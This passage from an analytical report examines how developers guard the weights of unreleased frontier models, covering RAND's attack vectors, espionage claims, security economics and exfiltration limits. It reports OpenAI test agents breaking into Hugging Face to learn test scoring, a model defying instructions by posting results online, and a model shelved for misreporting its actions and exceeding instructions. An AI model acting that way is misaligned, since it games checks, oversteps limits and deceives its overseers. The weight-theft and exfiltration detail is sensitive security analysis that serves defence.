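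The independent investigation can't settle the matter. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the takeover on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues state that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the overall extent of the security breach were also out of scope. OpenAI says that it had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings, but none of the findings it reports is about access to weights.

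The agents probably copied no weights, mainly because they had no use for them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was chiefly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, so that the agents could pass tasks they couldn't solve honestly. The largest download for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes of test data, and a 2-terabyte set of weights is about 2,700 times larger. But this is weak evidence about what someone who wanted the weights could have done with the same access.

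Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had already ignored the company's instruction to keep its test results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks later. The model published internal material, but a page of results is tiny compared with a set of weights. The article also says researchers are trying to prevent models from copying their own weights to servers outside the company, but it does not report that this has happened.

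### How studying a model widens access to it

The prototype had no customers and few human users, but Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents across the models involved, and many of the agents shared the same supporting software. The number of staff who may use a study-only model is a poor measure of its exposure if each of them can start a thousand copies that can run programs.

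Models under study can also get less protection than models on sale. OpenAI had systems that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for.

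A developer could avoid most of this by studying the model as Olah proposed, feeding it text and reading its activations without letting it run programs. The July incident is not evidence against that kind of research. But a developer who has withheld a model as too dangerous will probably want to know how dangerous it is, and testing whether it can break into computers requires giving it access to some and letting it try.

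The investigation shows one way outsiders can study a model without adding to the risk to its weights. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 records of what the agents had done and written. They could not run the prototype. By then OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", according to its July update (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the prototype either.

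The records were enough to reconstruct the attack in detail, but the investigators could not learn from them how the prototype would have behaved under different instructions. That would have required running it again. The records would have been even less useful to interpretability researchers, who work from activations, because a written record of an agent's actions doesn't include them.

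## Expert assessments of who would attack an unreleased model

Few of the intruders in the known cases were after a frontier model's weights, so the cases are a poor guide to what an attacker who wanted them could do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the most detailed public assessment of this, uses experts' judgements to estimate which kinds of attacker could carry out which kinds of attack. It does not estimate who would want a particular model. For an unreleased model, that depends on what a thief would gain, and the sources on this are mostly arguments, official warnings and a former employee's claim about spies.

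### How RAND made its estimates

Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government information security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two insider threat specialists. One co-author, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem.

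The authors used the interviews and published sources to list attack vectors, the separate ways an attacker could get closer to the weights. They included most vectors because someone had already used them in a real attack on a computer system. They also included some without such a record, several of them specific to AI, if most of the experts who commented thought them likely to appear. For a few advanced state techniques, they relied on several experts who said that real cases existed but had never become public.

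The experts then helped to score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker. They saw draft scores, objected to those they thought wrong, and discussed them in workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave a range or a remark instead of a number. The published scores are therefore rounded impressions of where opinion centred, although RAND disregarded opinions that known attacks contradicted.

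A high score means that one operation by that class of attacker, using that vector, would probably succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Success here means only getting closer to the weights, and a real theft may take several such steps. A leading developer should also have better defences than the average company, but an attacker who fails can try again. The experts considered whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk of a method if stealing the weights required it, but only on the assumption that the weights are worth stealing.

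### The 38 vectors

RAND sorts the vectors into nine groups.

| Group | Vectors | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacks on software that its owner has not updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in encryption or login software |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Less secure extra copies, wrong settings |
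| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Vendors with access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

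Several groups match cases described earlier. The Fireworks intruders used internal credentials and later a supplier. The little-used checkpoint that OpenAI found in late July 2026 is the kind of extra copy included in RAND's fourth group.

Keeping a model unreleased closes some of these routes. Outsiders can't distil it, or reconstruct it from its answers, which RAND calls model extraction. RAND considered how to protect weights in five settings, and the developer also avoids two of them, machines that belong to another organisation and a public online service for customers. That leaves training, research and the developer's internal use.

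A developer could also keep a study-only model on machines with no outside connection. RAND had commercial models in mind, which need to be available online, and this limits how far a company can isolate them. Research may reduce that advantage, though. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the whole file, so a company can make its staff work through an interface that makes copying hard. Interpretability researchers may need more access, because they sometimes alter the weights to see what changes.

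A USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device costs $180, according to RAND. At the more advanced end, RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code. It warns that such prices overstate what one more attack costs a state, because a state can develop a tool once and use it many times.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

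RAND classifies attackers by operational capacity (OC), which combines their resources and skills, and defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Class | Who might belong to it | Level that would probably stop them |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, and more experienced hackers making completely untargeted attempts | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | SL2 |
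| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies on standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable state institutions on their top-priority operations | SL5 |

Each class can do everything the classes below it can. OC4 and OC5 differ partly in how much the attacker wants the target. The top countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but even they rarely mount an OC5 operation, in which a dedicated team tailors its research to one target. The same agency could therefore treat a study-only model as a routine target or as one of its few top priorities. SL4 would probably be enough in the first case, but the developer would need SL5 in the second.

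According to RAND's scores, eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. RAND also generally introduces a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack, so the levels show roughly which attackers it thought capable of which attacks. Thorough, routine sweeps for unauthorised devices start at SL3, which suggests that RAND thought criminals or insiders could plant them. Protection of the weight storage against eavesdropping and against the simplest ways of reading signals from equipment starts at SL4, which suggests a state attacker. RAND adjusted the levels for other reasons too, so neither inference is exact.

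Insiders deserve particular attention when only staff can reach a model. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) does not cover them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds a programme to detect insider threats and the interface that makes copying hard, and it reduces the number of people with access to the weights.

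The experts agreed much less about states. Their opinions on what OC1 to OC3 could do were fairly close, but they disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the attackers who worry people most. RAND thinks the estimates may well be too low, since many of its national security experts said that most of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, and people who work in national security may be inclined to see threats, but the claim is consistent with how long F5 took to discover its intruders.

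State cyber forces are large. RAND cites a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, a remark by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and an alleged North Korean budget of $400 million to $800 million. These figures support the view that states could afford to try to steal weights, but they cover every kind of target, so they don't show that any state has chosen to.

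The scores have not changed since 2024. RAND revised the report in June of that year, but only to add acknowledgements, correct the formatting and add to the appendix on attack vectors. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face without a person directing each step, which suggests that a skilled intrusion now needs fewer skilled people. If so, criminals may now be able to carry out some attacks that the experts thought only a state could.

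### What a state would gain

When a developer sells a model, foreign governments and companies can get some of its abilities without breaking in, by using or distilling it. In his 2026 testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an April White House statement that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

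Withholding a model is good for security overall, but it makes the weights more attractive to steal. A state that wants the abilities of a model on sale can buy access fairly easily instead of attempting a difficult theft. If the model is withheld, the state has to steal the weights or build something comparable itself.

China has a particular reason to prefer stealing a trained model, because it is short of chips. Feith quotes estimates that Huawei may make only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity this year as the United States. That shortage makes it very hard to train a frontier model, but matters much less for running a stolen copy, which needs only a few dozen chips. Theft would let a state skip training, the stage that American export controls on chips hinder most. The shortage would still limit how many copies China could run, so a stolen model might meet the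 needs of a team of military hackers but not those of a whole economy.

Feith's testimony opens with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which the Chinese army uses a frontier model stolen from an American company to find weak points in US military networks. He tells the committee that pieces of each part of this scenario have already happened. No state theft of a leading model is publicly confirmed, so that part remains speculation. Still, one private copy and a few months' lead would be enough for the use he describes.

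A state probably cares little that a test version lacks safeguards, because it could train refusals out of a model, as hobbyists already do. It is more likely to want the test version because nobody can buy it.

A developer's public statements also affect who would attack. If a developer announced that a model was too good at finding security flaws to release, intelligence agencies would learn that it was worth having. OpenAI gave attackers less reason to want GPT-6.1 Astra when it explained that it had shelved the model for misreporting its own actions and exceeding its instructions.

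### What criminals would gain

RAND puts major criminal groups in OC3, so a company below SL3 should worry about them. But a criminal group has to make money from the weights, which it could try to do through extortion, resale or attacks that use the model.

Extortion needs the least equipment, because a thief can threaten to publish a file without running it. A developer that withheld a model because it was dangerous would fear publication far more than Mistral did. But paying would gain it little, because it couldn't verify that the criminals had deleted their copies. A company that thinks this through should refuse to pay, although victims of ordinary data theft sometimes pay for equally worthless promises.

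Resale has a similar problem. A buyer would want to see the model work before paying, so the seller would have to run it or let the buyer run it. The seller would also have to persuade the buyer that nobody else was getting a copy, and the price would collapse if the file appeared on a public site. An established company could hardly admit to using stolen weights, which leaves governments among the most plausible customers. A state could thus get a model from criminals it had never hired, even if the developer thought no state had noticed the model and protected it only against criminals.

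Criminals would need hardware to use a stolen model in attacks. A 2-terabyte model needs 25 chips with an H100's memory. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, these would cost $75 an hour, or $54,000 for a month of continuous use, which a successful ransomware group could pay. A stronger reason for criminals not to steal the model is that open-weight models and stolen access keys already meet most of their needs, as the thefts of October 2026 suggest. They would need a withheld model only if it could do something profitable that those can't, such as finding flaws that other models miss.

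Terrorist organisations, which RAND puts in the same class, don't need to make a profit. They would need money for the hardware, people able to run the model, and a goal that open-weight models couldn't help them achieve.

### Why a spy might look elsewhere

People can't set out to steal a model they have never heard of, so a developer could keep a study-only model's existence secret. This would probably help a good deal against hobbyists and most criminals, but less against a state with a source inside the company or access to its staff chat. Thieves can also find a model without knowing about it in advance. The criminals at Fireworks seem to have come across customers' models while collecting keys and data. Secrecy would also hamper research, since the developer would have to hide which model its findings came from.

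A second reason for attackers to leave the weights alone is that research ideas may be worth more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. For language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would let a developer reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing. A thief who takes the weights instead gets a single model, which will become outdated.

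Ideas are also easier to steal. Companies can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but ideas are in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can reveal one in a conversation or at a conference even if the weights are on an isolated machine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 vectors for stealing ideas. Their experts rated human intelligence (spying through people) and other non-digital routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

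The 2026 report does not claim, however, that insights are worth more than weights. It gives the example of an organisation that might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thought attackers were more likely to go for the weights. The report builds on the 2024 levels for weights without replacing them. It also says that protecting an insight requires protecting the underlying model, since the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

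Ideas are also less useful than weights to a state in a hurry, because it still has to gather data, find chips and train a model. If the gap in computing between two countries were fiftyfold, the low end of the estimate for Huawei, closing it with better algorithms alone would mean halving the computing needed to train a model between five and six times. At the historical rate, that would take almost four years. This comparison is crude because China also imports, rents and smuggles chips, and much of the historical progress came from published research that nobody had to steal. But it shows why a government short of chips might want the weights even if it already had a good source of ideas. A patient government with many chips would have more reason to concentrate on the ideas.

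Rivals may also soon catch up, as Rodriguez suggested to Nevo. That reduces the value of a theft most for countries with strong AI companies. Russia, Iran and North Korea would wait longer for a domestic equivalent, but they too can use any open-weight model that matches the unreleased one. Stealing a study-only model that is only a little better than the products on sale would therefore be a poor use of an intelligence agency's best people.

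### Testimony to Congress

Former officials warned of Chinese espionage against American companies at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, which covered threats to the United States 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, as saying that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that American counterintelligence had fallen behind because the fight against terrorism diverted resources from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms.

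These are informed opinions about what China wants. Defense One also cites official assessments that China has stolen data on military aircraft, and accusations by the White House and AI companies that Chinese firms distil American models. Both make it more believable that China would steal weights if it could, but neither is an example of China stealing weights. The witnesses were also arguing for more government attention to the problem, which gave them reason to stress it.

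Feith calls the laboratories "prime targets" and lists cyber penetration, compromised insiders and distillation as the main threats. As evidence of the insider threat, he relies on Linwei Ding's conviction for economic espionage, but the trial judge threw out the espionage counts in August.

David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told another House committee that for Beijing, "Corporate America, professors, academic researchers, are all fair targets," according to Mangalorean's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. His evidence about AI was again a reported case of distillation, by Alibaba against Anthropic. But if he is right about professors, a developer that sends a withheld model's weights to a university for study has to consider whether the university could protect them from an intelligence service.

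### Claims of spies inside the companies

On 13 October 2026, prosecutors and company officials announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses him of hiding a sophisticated recording device in an office where staff often held confidential meetings on product plans, strategy and dealings with government. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the incident showed how far people would go to overtake the United States in AI or stay close behind it.

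No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations, and Clayton used the case to argue that the United States must win the AI race, which is administration policy. If the allegations are true, they fit the theft of ideas better than the theft of weights, because a microphone can pick up plans, research methods and perhaps the name of an unreleased model, but it can't copy a terabyte file. RAND's SL3, which includes sweeps for listening devices, would have been relevant here.

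A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon had made a much broader claim, telling the podcaster Patrick Bet-David he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. In his view, China could take the companies' advances at any time. Coxon spent three years on the early training of models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September.

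Coxon's evidence is thin. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he said that people at the companies talked about spies, sometimes as a joke, but he named nobody and acknowledged that he was not a specialist in security procedures. The claim also supports his view that American companies should slow down, because racing ahead gains them little if China can copy whatever they build. Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* reports that Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the accusation irresponsible.

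Coxon may still be right, because a large workforce may well include a spy even when each employee is very unlikely to be one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the two companies employ 5,000 people between them and that each has a one in 2,000 chance of working for a foreign service. The chance of at least one spy would be about 92 per cent. But if only 50 of those people could reach the weights of a study-only model, the chance of a spy among them would be about 2.5 per cent. The real risk would be higher, because intelligence services would aim for those 50 jobs. Even so, a spy on the staff is a much smaller threat to the weights if the developer gives very few people access to them.

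Coxon proposes stricter vetting. He says the companies don't run background checks suited to a technology that could become a super-weapon, and he expects, with some regret, that the government will eventually bar Chinese citizens from such work. Antena 3 cites a think tank's estimate that researchers from China make up 38 per cent of the top AI specialists working in the United States. A ban would therefore deprive the companies of much of their talent, and it would not have kept out a Saudi engineer. Vetting the few people who handle a withheld model would do the companies far less harm, and would cover employees of any nationality whom a foreign service might bribe or threaten.

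## Economic theory on guarding a model that earns no revenue

A company that sells a model can lose customers if a rival steals the model, so it has a direct reason to pay for security. A study-only model has no customers. Its developer would still lose something if it were stolen, but people outside the company might lose far more. Economists expect a company in this position to spend too little on security, and a formula that two University of Maryland professors published in 2002 gives a rough estimate of the shortfall.

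### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* (Farrow, 2016) interprets "information sets" to include algorithms and intellectual property, so the theory can reasonably cover weights too.

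Gordon and Loeb describe the information with three numbers. The first is the money the firm would lose in a breach, and the second is the probability that someone attacks. They assume the firm can't change either, so they multiply the two and call the result *L*. If a theft would cost a developer $4 billion and the chance that anyone attempts it is one in ten, *L* is $400 million. The third number, the vulnerability *v*, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no further security.

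The firm then spends an amount *z* on security, which lowers the chance of a successful attack from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*). Each extra dollar lowers the chance less than the one before, and no finite sum brings it to zero. The firm's net gain is [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*, the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. It should keep spending only as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss.

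To get an amount from this rule, one has to assume how fast security improves with spending. One of the simplest formulas that Gordon and Loeb consider is *S* = *v*/(*az* + 1), where *a* measures how much protection a dollar buys. The best amount follows in three steps:

1. Another dollar prevents *avL*/(*az* + 1)² of expected loss.
2. That equals one dollar when *az* + 1 = √(*vaL*), so the firm should spend *z* = (√(*vaL*) − 1)/*a*.
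3. Putting this *z* back into the formula for *S* shows that an attack still succeeds with probability √(*v*/(*aL*)).

If *vaL* is 1 or less, even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Above that, the square roots mean that if *L* is 25 times smaller for a study-only model, the firm spends roughly a fifth as much to guard it, and an attack is five times as likely to succeed.

### A worked example

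Suppose that *v* is 0.5 and *a* is 1, with money counted in millions of dollars. A developer has a product with an *L* of 10,000 and a study-only model with an *L* of 400, which would rise to 50,000 if it included everybody's losses and not just the developer's. All these inputs are invented, because nobody has measured them for any AI model.

| What the spender counts | *L* ($ million) | Best spending ($ million) | Chance that an attack succeeds |
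|---|---|---|---|
| Product, developer's own loss | 10,000 | 70 | 0.7% |
| Study-only model, developer's own loss | 400 | 13 | 3.5% |
| Study-only model, everybody's losses | 50,000 | 157 | 0.3% |

Spending $13 million on guarding the study-only model is reasonable for the developer, because another million would cost it more than it would save it. But an additional $144 million would prevent about $1.6 billion in expected losses across society as a whole.

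The ratios in the table depend much less on guesswork than the amounts do. Under this formula, the study-only model is five times as exposed as the product whenever its *L* is 1/25 of the product's and both have the same *v* and *a*. Changing *a* or *v* for both would change the percentages but not the ratio, as long as the developer spends something on each.

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of formulas they study, a firm should never spend more on security than about 37 per cent of the loss it would expect with no extra security. For the formula above, the limit is 25 per cent, and the spending in the table is far below that. They left open whether the 37 per cent ceiling holds for other formulas. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2007) describes the model as "at least partially confirmed" in empirical tests, but this is Gordon and Loeb's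 own school, and tests on ordinary companies wouldn't show how quickly spending makes weights safer. In a later article on the model, the school (2024) cautioned that there is no "silver bullet" for deriving the right budget.

### Losses that fall on other people

A firm's decisions can impose costs on others, which economists call externalities. The White House Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest rationally in cybersecurity. In a 2015 paper with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, Gordon and Loeb added such losses to their model and found that counting them should raise a firm's security spending by at most 37 per cent of the loss other people would otherwise expect.

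In the worked example, that limit would be about $9 billion, while the formula gives an increase of only $144 million. The 2015 result is therefore little use for setting a budget here, but it does show that the case for spending more has a limit, even for someone who counts every victim.

The example also stretches the theory beyond its intended use, since Gordon and Loeb say they did not design it for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a one in a thousand chance of losing $1 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million. Hardly anyone thinks that way about a disaster, and Gordon and Loeb note that a more cautious firm would spend more. If a stolen AI model could help someone start an epidemic, $157 million is probably too low even if every other input is correct.

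A developer may care about other people's losses without anyone forcing it to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October to sell shares to the public, states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. In the example, a developer that gave other people's losses a tenth of the weight of its own would spend about $51 million guarding the study-only model and cut the chance of a successful attack to 1 per cent, which would remove most of the extra risk.

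But the duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight each one gets. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders will keep 50.1 per cent of the votes, so outside shareholders could not outvote them if they chose expensive security. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the company used the filing to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. A prospectus is written to sell shares, so it's a poor guide to whether the founders would spend heavily on security.

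### When the attacker is a state

The formula used so far can overstate how much spending reduces risk. With *a* at 1, the first $1 million spent halves the chance of a successful attack. That might be true if the attacker is an amateur whom basic precautions would stop, but it is hard to believe if the attacker is an intelligence agency.

Gordon and Loeb's second formula, *S* = *v*^(*az* + 1), fits a strong attacker better because it makes very vulnerable information extremely expensive to protect. Suppose a state's attack has a 90 per cent chance of success, so *v* is 0.9, and *a* is 0.01. With the same values of *L* as before, the developer should spend about $2.1 billion on its product, which would reduce the chance to about 9.5 per cent. It should spend nothing extra on the study-only model, because the first dollar would prevent only 38 cents of expected loss and every later dollar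 would prevent less. The risk to that model would therefore stay at 90 per cent. Somebody counting the full $50 billion loss would spend about $3.7 billion on the same weights and reduce the risk to below 2 per cent.

These figures are also invented, and *a* could easily be ten times higher or lower. But the gap between a product and a study-only model can be much wider than the fivefold difference in the first example, as these figures show. A developer may guard its products against states and decide, sensibly from its own point of view, not to try to do the same for a model that earns nothing.

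Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can always buy a little more security, but a developer moving up one of RAND's levels has to put a whole group of measures in place. With *v* at 0.5, the study-only model's expected loss is $200 million, so the developer wouldn't pay $250 million even for perfect protection. It would pay that much to protect the product, whose expected loss is $5 billion.

### Whether a study-only model is easier to guard

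Thieves have fewer ways to reach a study-only model than a product, so its vulnerability, *v*, should be lower. This is a good objection to the worked example, which gave both models the same *v*.

The remaining risk is √(*v*/(*aL*)), so a lower *L* raises it unless *v* falls by at least the same factor. With *L* down from 10,000 to 400, *v* would have to fall 25-fold, from 0.5 to 0.02, for the risk to match the product's 0.7 per cent. The developer would then reach that level by spending less than $2 million, so a small security budget does not prove that a model is badly protected.

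A drop to 0.02 seems possible against amateurs and most criminals if the model is on an isolated machine that only a handful of people can use. It seems unlikely against a state, which can bribe staff, plant its own or tamper with equipment even when the model isn't offered to the public. Researchers also need to use the model, which limits how far the developer can lock it away. Gordon and Loeb's example of completely invulnerable information is a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, where nobody can use it.

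Withholding the model can also make an attack more likely, since a state can't buy access to it. A greater chance of attack raises *L*, so the developer spends more on security, but not enough to offset the added risk. If the chance of an attack quadrupled, the developer would roughly double its spending under the first formula. Each attack would then be half as likely to succeed, but the overall chance of a theft would still double.

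### Why the developer might lose more than it seems

Some study-only models may earn money later. For instance, OpenAI plans to use the base model of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in later products. In the worked example, a one in five chance that the study-only model becomes a product with an *L* of 10,000 would add 2,000 to its *L*. The developer would then spend about $34 million instead of $13 million, and the chance of a successful attack would be 1.4 per cent.

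That helps as long as the commercial prospect lasts. Once the developer has something better to sell, the old weights lose most of their business value, though they may still help a criminal or a terrorist. Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, so it leaves out this decline. A developer that recalculated every year would cut its security budget as the commercial value fell, even if the danger to outsiders had not fallen.

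The developer could also lose business on its other models. A rival could use a stolen study-only model to compete with the developer's products, or customers could lose trust in a company that let dangerous weights get out. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic's own business. On that view, *L* depends on the developer's whole business, and a developer with large sales could lose a lot from the theft of a model it never sold.

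This is probably the best reason to think that the $400 million in the example is too low, but it depends heavily on people finding out about the theft. Secrecy about thefts therefore also weakens the incentive to prevent them. Suppose news of the theft would add $10 billion to *L*, but has only a one in ten chance of getting out. *L* would rise from $400 million to $1.4 billion, and the developer would spend about $25 million. If the theft were certain to become public, the developer would spend about $71 million, more than it spends on the product.

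Companies also can't lose more than they are worth. If a theft did a trillion dollars of damage, a start-up worth $5 billion would go bankrupt and leave others to bear the rest of the loss. A very large developer has more to lose and so has more reason to be careful, at least if courts would hold it liable.

### Defences that products have already paid for

A developer with products on sale already pays guards, vets staff and watches its network for intruders. A study-only model kept behind the same defences gets much of this protection at almost no extra cost. Gordon and Loeb do not cover a single investment that protects several sets of information with linked risks, but their first formula can be applied to a simple version of this case. Adding the study-only model's *L* of 400 to the product's 10,000 raises the best joint budget from about $70 million to $71 million, and both models then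 have a risk of 0.7 per cent.

This addresses much of a large developer's worry about cost, provided that the study-only model gets the same protection. The events of July 2026 are a warning that it may not, because OpenAI had better monitoring than it was using for a research prototype it never meant to sell.

Sharing a defence also means that an intruder who gets through it can take both sets of weights at once, a disadvantage that the simple calculation leaves out. A university or small laboratory with no commercial model would have to pay for the whole defence itself.

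### What security costs besides money

Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that security burdens companies more by slowing work than by making them spend money on staff and equipment. Fewer employees can contribute to a project if access to the weights is restricted, and fewer people look at each problem if teams can't discuss each other's methods. Researchers already complain about company phones and two-factor logins, so a ban on personal electronics in the office might send some of them to a competitor.

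Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thought in 2025 that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest rival. He argues that no company in that race could accept a measure that halved its speed, so companies tighten security gradually, as far as they think competition allows. He expected that this would not stop the most capable states. He also points out that a company might lose nothing from a theft the public never hears about, even if users and national security suffer. In Gordon and Loeb's terms, the developer then omits losses that fall on others from *L*.

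His argument applies only partly to a study-only model. Security measures that slow the work don't delay any sales, so each unit of real cost provides more protection, which amounts to a higher *a*. But *a* has to rise as far as *L* has fallen, 25-fold in the example, to bring the risk back down to the product's level. Much of the cost of the slowdown also remains, because researchers' time is expensive. If 50 people costing $1 million a year each lost a tenth of their time to security procedures, the developer would lose $5 million a year, more than a third of the $13 million budget.

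Brundage half-jokingly uses "security doomer" for someone who thinks protecting AI from top state attackers is either impossible or not worth the delay. He disagrees, at least about weights. Like RAND, he thinks most people can work with a model without direct access to its weights. He also thinks a developer could balance safety and convenience differently for each model. But strict rules may most slow interpretability researchers, who are the people who most need a study-only model.

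Brundage also wants companies and governments to share the cost. Governments often fund research when a company would otherwise pay for it and others would get much of the benefit. He suggests public or philanthropic money for hardware that protects weights while they are in use, and for free software that lets employees query and adapt a model without being able to take it. Such tools would raise *a* for every developer that adopted them, including a university with no product revenue to pay for its defences. For a study-only model, this seems more promising than waiting for the developer to find a commercial reason to protect it, since other people would bear most of the losses from a theft or leak.

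### What developers are known to have spent

No AI developer has published a budget for guarding a particular model, whether on sale or withheld, so outsiders cannot check whether developers actually spend less on guarding study-only models. The available evidence concerns whole companies or delays.

A lack of money would not explain weak protection, at least at Anthropic. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to the Indian Express's report on its share filing. If everybody's losses counted, the right amount to spend on guarding the study-only model would be $157 million, less than 2 per cent of that computing bill. Anthropic also held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as Zvi notes.

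Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier base model by more than a month while it improved protection against theft of its weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), which draws on Reuters. The company told investors that such delays can postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors. This fits Brundage's view that the main sacrifice is time. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter came to about $5.6 billion a month, so a delay that cost it even 1 per cent of one month's sales would cost about $56 million.

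This is good evidence that a leading developer will make serious sacrifices for security before the weights exist, which is the best time to do it. It is weaker evidence about study-only models, because Anthropic's warning about lost revenue implies that it expected the new model to earn some and so had commercial reasons to protect it. Delaying a model that would never go on sale should cost less, but the developer would also gain less by protecting it.

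CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that in the filing the company names states and its own insiders as possible threats to its models, and mentions people who might use a false identity to get a job there. Companies going public have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so the filing doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on guarding against any of them.

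OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest thing to a public comparison between a model for sale and one kept inside the company. Ray quotes OpenAI's Saachi Jain as wanting development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users", but in practice the company set a higher bar for releasing the model than for keeping it. That bar concerns how the model behaves, and a model that misleads users does more harm when millions of people use it than when a few researchers do. This reasoning doesn't apply to theft, because a thief can give the model to any number of users.

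## Experiments on copying weights out and on stopping it

An intruder who has reached the machine that holds a model's weights still has to get the file out. Because the file is large, a developer can stretch the theft from minutes to months by setting an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the protected system in a given time. Researchers have recently tested how small a thief could make the file and how well a developer could spot weights hidden in a model's answers. They were mostly concerned with models that serve customers. A study-only model has no customers, so its developer can set a much tighter limit, but interpretability research on it produces more data than the weights contain.

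### How long copying takes

The time a thief needs to copy out a model's weights is their compressed size divided by the amount of data that can leave each day without anyone noticing. An unrestricted 10-gigabit-per-second network link could carry a 2-terabyte model in less than half an hour. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy would take 200 days, or 12.5 days if the thief first compressed the file to a sixteenth of its size.

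Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, report compressing a small model by about that much with little loss of quality. They suggest that 160-fold compression may be possible on a larger model, though they didn't test how well a model compressed that far would work.

| Daily egress limit | No compression | 16-fold | 160-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
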